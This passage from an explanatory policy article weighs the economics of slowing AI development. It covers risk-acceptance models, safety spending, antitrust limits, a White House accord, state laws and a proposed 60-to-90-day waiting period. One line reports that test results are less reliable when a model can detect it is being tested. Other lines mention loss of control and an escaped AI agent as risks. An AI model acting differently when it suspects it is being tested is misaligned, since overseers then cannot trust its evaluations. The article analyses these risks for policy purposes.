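When γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, so even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk. On Jones's scale, life is worth 6 at today's consumption and 7 at unlimited consumption. A society whose income would otherwise never grow should therefore accept a risk of at most one in seven to reach unlimited consumption. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to one in 14, or 7.1 percent. The limit does not apply to gains from longer lives, so the figures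 in the last column are much higher.

Governments more often decide whether to delay AI by a year than whether to give it up forever, and Jones's formulas can be applied to that choice too. When γ is 2, a one-year delay in reaching 10 percent growth does as much harm as 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk. The figure is about 0.6 points if AI would also halve the death rate, and 0.7 points if γ is 1 and the death rate stays the same. Suppose AI carries a 5 percent risk and an extra year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, or 0.5 points. The delay is then clearly worthwhile in the first case and not quite worthwhile in the other two. A forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma* extends the model to include a pause, and its corrected calculations favor pausing in some cases.

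People in poor countries gain more from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to accept larger risks than rich people would. A slowdown that suits Americans might therefore not suit Nigerians, although Nigerians would share the risk if America raced. The model also treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten. Many people consider extinction much worse than that, and counting it as worse would lower every figure in the table.

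### How much safety is worth buying

A government can also spend money to make AI safer without slowing it. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. From that figure, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 6 to 12 percent of income a year, without placing any value on future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

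This is the most a government should pay to remove the whole risk, but money may remove only part of it. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Half of that risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In the model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest. Spending nothing is best in the model if the risk is a tenth as large as in the main case, or if the money is a fifth as effective.

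The 15.8 percent figure does not fit the $100,000 calculation. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to count ten years of spending as one, which understates the cost of safety tenfold. With the full cost included, the first dollar spent in the main case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the optimal government spending would be zero.

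A simpler test avoids this problem. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. If survival is worth three times as much because it also protects a future generation, a reduction of 0.03 points is enough.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Nobody knows whether that much money could remove a twelfth of the risk, and a commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of having made it worse. Funders would probably choose the best projects first, so the case for spending more than today is stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP.

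### When waiting teaches anything

Delay is worth more if people learn from it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology has a 20 percent chance of a hidden flaw, which would cause a disaster after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology when the disaster struck could not switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of a flaw, which falls to 13 percent after ten years and 8 percent after 20.

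In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if a new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, society should take about 40 years to adopt the new one everywhere. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a faster-growing technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also puts most of the technology's value in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses little of it. Competing companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they may start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy.

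Their model assumes that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the best time to adopt a technology can depend on this assumption. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 a year and has a 30 percent chance of doing damage of 4 a year, and people can find out whether it is harmful only by using it. The first year of use is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 on average. But if that year reveals any damage and people can then stop, they have a 70 percent chance of another year's benefit. The total is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so they should adopt the technology immediately.

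If people could not stop, two years of full use would cause an average loss of 0.4, so they should stay away or start with a small trial. If a laboratory could find the damage within a year, people should wait for its results and gain the 0.7 without the initial loss.

AI risks differ in whether people can learn from the harm and stop it. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings, but Gans doubts they can predict how people will behave. A school has to use an AI tutor to find out whether it makes students lazy, and can usually stop if it does. But human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Governments could therefore let people use existing models freely and still slow the training of much stronger ones.

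The value of that slowdown depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have. Amodei thinks they can learn a great deal, but test results are less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested. Some uses of the extra time don't depend on such tests. The Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* mentions better security at biological laboratories, which would help against any model.

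### The case against slowing down

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly 30 million more deaths. Once the technology works, those deaths are much less speculative than an AI takeover. To save as many people alive today, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points. If the danger turned out to be tiny, a government that slowed AI would have caused millions more deaths than it prevented.

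Faster cures are the best argument for speed, but new drugs take years to reach patients. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and expects AI to overload the regulators with new candidates. While drugs are waiting for approval, delaying the next model by a few months may cause few extra deaths. The delay would do more harm if governments speed up approval, as Amodei wants them to, or if AI can replace the slow clinical trials. Researchers can also keep looking for drugs with today's models during a slowdown.

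A rival state could use the delay to catch up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If America alone slowed its labs by two years, it would probably lose that lead. Neither Jones nor Acemoglu and Lensman include a rival, so their results do not cover this risk.

The United States could slow down for less time than its lead over China and still be ahead, and limits on chip exports could make that lead longer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, reports that Amodei supports three bills aimed at restraining China. But a slowdown that short allows only a few months of safety work, which may not be enough, and a longer one needs China's cooperation.

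Rules may also protect the leading companies from small competitors, as Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* (2025) argues about separate AI laws in 50 states. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker that Amodei's plan would leave the officials in charge unsupervised. Officials also know less about AI than the companies do, which Amodei gives as one reason Anthropic asked only for disclosure rules until 2026.

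The first of these complaints is fairly easy to answer, because a law can exempt small developers. Amodei's June proposal would cover only models above a certain amount of computing power. It would let the government block a model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that makes these worse) and would include protection against political favoritism. The fear of powerful officials is harder to answer, because a government that can block dangerous models could use the same power to punish a company it dislikes.

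### What each instrument can fix

Racing developers cut corners on safety because they want the rewards of winning, because others bear part of the harm, and because they cannot trust or observe one another. No single policy addresses all of these causes.

| Instrument | What it changes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule on speed | A developer can no longer get ahead by being careless | Delays benefits and needs close monitoring |
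| Liability | A developer pays for harm to others | Fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns |
| Safety subsidies | Safety work becomes cheaper | Labs may respond by racing faster |
| Limits on compute | Every lab has less to race with | Can raise the risk in some cases |
| Fewer developers | Fewer rivals share the danger | Higher prices, and less variety in research |
| Audits and disclosure | Outsiders and rivals can see the danger | The prize is as tempting as before |

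A common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe the most in Gan's model. Limiting every lab to using 10 percent of its compute for capability research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 52 percent and lengthen the period until AI outperforms top experts from 18 to about 28 months. By Jones's formulas, a ten-month delay does about as much harm as 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of extinction risk. The rule would therefore be worthwhile even if Gan's model exaggerated its benefit tenfold, but not if safety researchers learned nothing in those ten months.

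Liability works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage. That is more than six times Anthropic's value at its listing, so the company could not pay for most of it. Liability can also discourage useful work. Galasso and Luo, cited by Gans, found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after suppliers faced a possible extension of product liability.

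A tax can charge companies before anything goes wrong. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the right tax on a sector equals the expected damage to outsiders from the sector's early adoption of the technology. Suppose a disaster would cost outsiders as much each year as the sector produces. With the figures above and growth of 2.6 percent, the tax starts at 36 percent of output and falls to 15 percent after 20 years without a disaster. Unlike the automation tax, it doesn't depend on lost wages. Officials would need to know the damage in every sector to set the tax correctly, so Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest the simpler option of keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a certain date.

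Subsidies for safety research lose some of their effect if labs respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, making safety research 50 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent if labs kept the same pace, but only to 59 percent once they used the extra safety to go faster. Combining the subsidy with a speed limit would avoid this problem. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, which would both discourage racing and fund safety.

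Limits on compute are attractive because officials can count chips more easily than they can judge research. But in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such a limit can make a catastrophe more likely when there are only a few developers. Reducing the number of developers is not a safer option, since Polborn found that risk was highest with two. Audits and disclosure cost little, cause little delay, and make a common rule easier to enforce.

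### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies could try to agree on a common rule without waiting for a government. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or on how much they sell. An agreement to release new models less often comes close to this, because it would limit what the companies offer for sale.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers must show that the companies agreed on something, and several executives who praise the same essay may simply share an opinion. But the more specific and binding a promise is, the more it looks like an agreement, so the law discourages the kind of promise that would make rivals trust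 one another.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Gan explains that the Justice Department already treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the benefits of such a project against the harm to competition. This leniency could cover shared tests and security standards, but it is much less clear that it would cover a promise to train fewer models.

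Gan thinks the law can distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but warns that an antitrust exemption might still do harm. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit on the pace of AI development set by Congress would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not conspired. It would also bind a lab that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

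### The White House Accord and the state laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, consists mostly of audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams to check the controls and hire outside auditors. A board committee of independent directors will oversee the results. According to Reuters, the companies agreed in December to have the teams and auditors in place by December 31, and minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

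The accord has no penalties and no speed limit, so in Gan's model it can lower the risk but not slow the race. It also does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a developer holds back because it can see whether its rival is holding back too. A rival cannot see this from an audit that only the company's own board reads. The companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

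Three states have stronger laws. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to The Paypers, it applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it exempts the small labs that Reason worries about. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

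These laws help the public see the danger, but they don't reduce the rewards of winning the race. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry a company more. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that written reports mean much when a company wants to evade them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law but treats a separate policy as the real one.

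Companies and states disagree about whether a federal law should replace these state laws. In 2025, Reason supported a ten-year ban on state AI rules when Congress had no federal rules to replace them. Amodei opposed the ban, and now wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they obey every regulation.

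### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's essay of November 30 outlines a federal law with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarizes:

- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent experts test the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
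- A powerful new model waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successor.
- Companies meet set safety standards before they advance any further.

The accord and the state laws lack the waiting period and the safety standards because these requirements would directly limit how fast a lab can get ahead. A government agency could also extend the waiting period.

The time a lab loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If the model would double the speed, a lab that waits 90 days to use it loses 45 days, because it could have done the same work in 45 days with the model. The lab loses 15 days if the model would make research 1.2 times as fast, and 81 days if it would make research ten times as fast. The rule therefore delays research only slightly while AI is a modest help, and much more as research approaches full automation. It would also allow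 at most four to six generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, however fast research became.

If China did not adopt the same rule, each 90-day wait at double speed would use up a month and a half of the American lead, so four waits would use up a six-month lead. Anthropic's own 14-day wait shortens its lead by only a week at that speed, a loss the company can accept even though its American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind.

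Enforcement would be harder than counting days, because inspectors would have to know when a lab had finished a model and whether anyone was using it for research. Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, and a similar exemption in a law would tempt companies to label other research as safety work. The evaluators inside the labs would have to catch this, so the fourth part of the plan depends heavily on the third.

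Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a ban or a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. In Jones's terms, a permanent ban gives up every gain in the table above, so it makes sense only if the risk would stay above the acceptable level no matter how long researchers worked to reduce it. A temporary limit can make sense under much less pessimistic assumptions, because the added safety only has to outweigh what is lost by the delay.

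### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown when Amodei first proposed one in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This suspicion is understandable because Amodei supported limits on chip exports. Those limits give America more time to slow down, but they also give China a reason to doubt America's motives.

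The two governments have since taken small steps. After a summit later that month, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

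An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. It would not reveal how fast the other side's labs are moving, which each government would need to know before it slowed its own. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has suggested the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a slowdown, and said that the leading labs would need a credible way to prove they had slowed down. Inspectors could count missiles, but a lab can speed up its research without building anything visible from outside. If both governments let them in, inspectors could count large data centers and check how the labs use them. Neither government has publicly offered this access.
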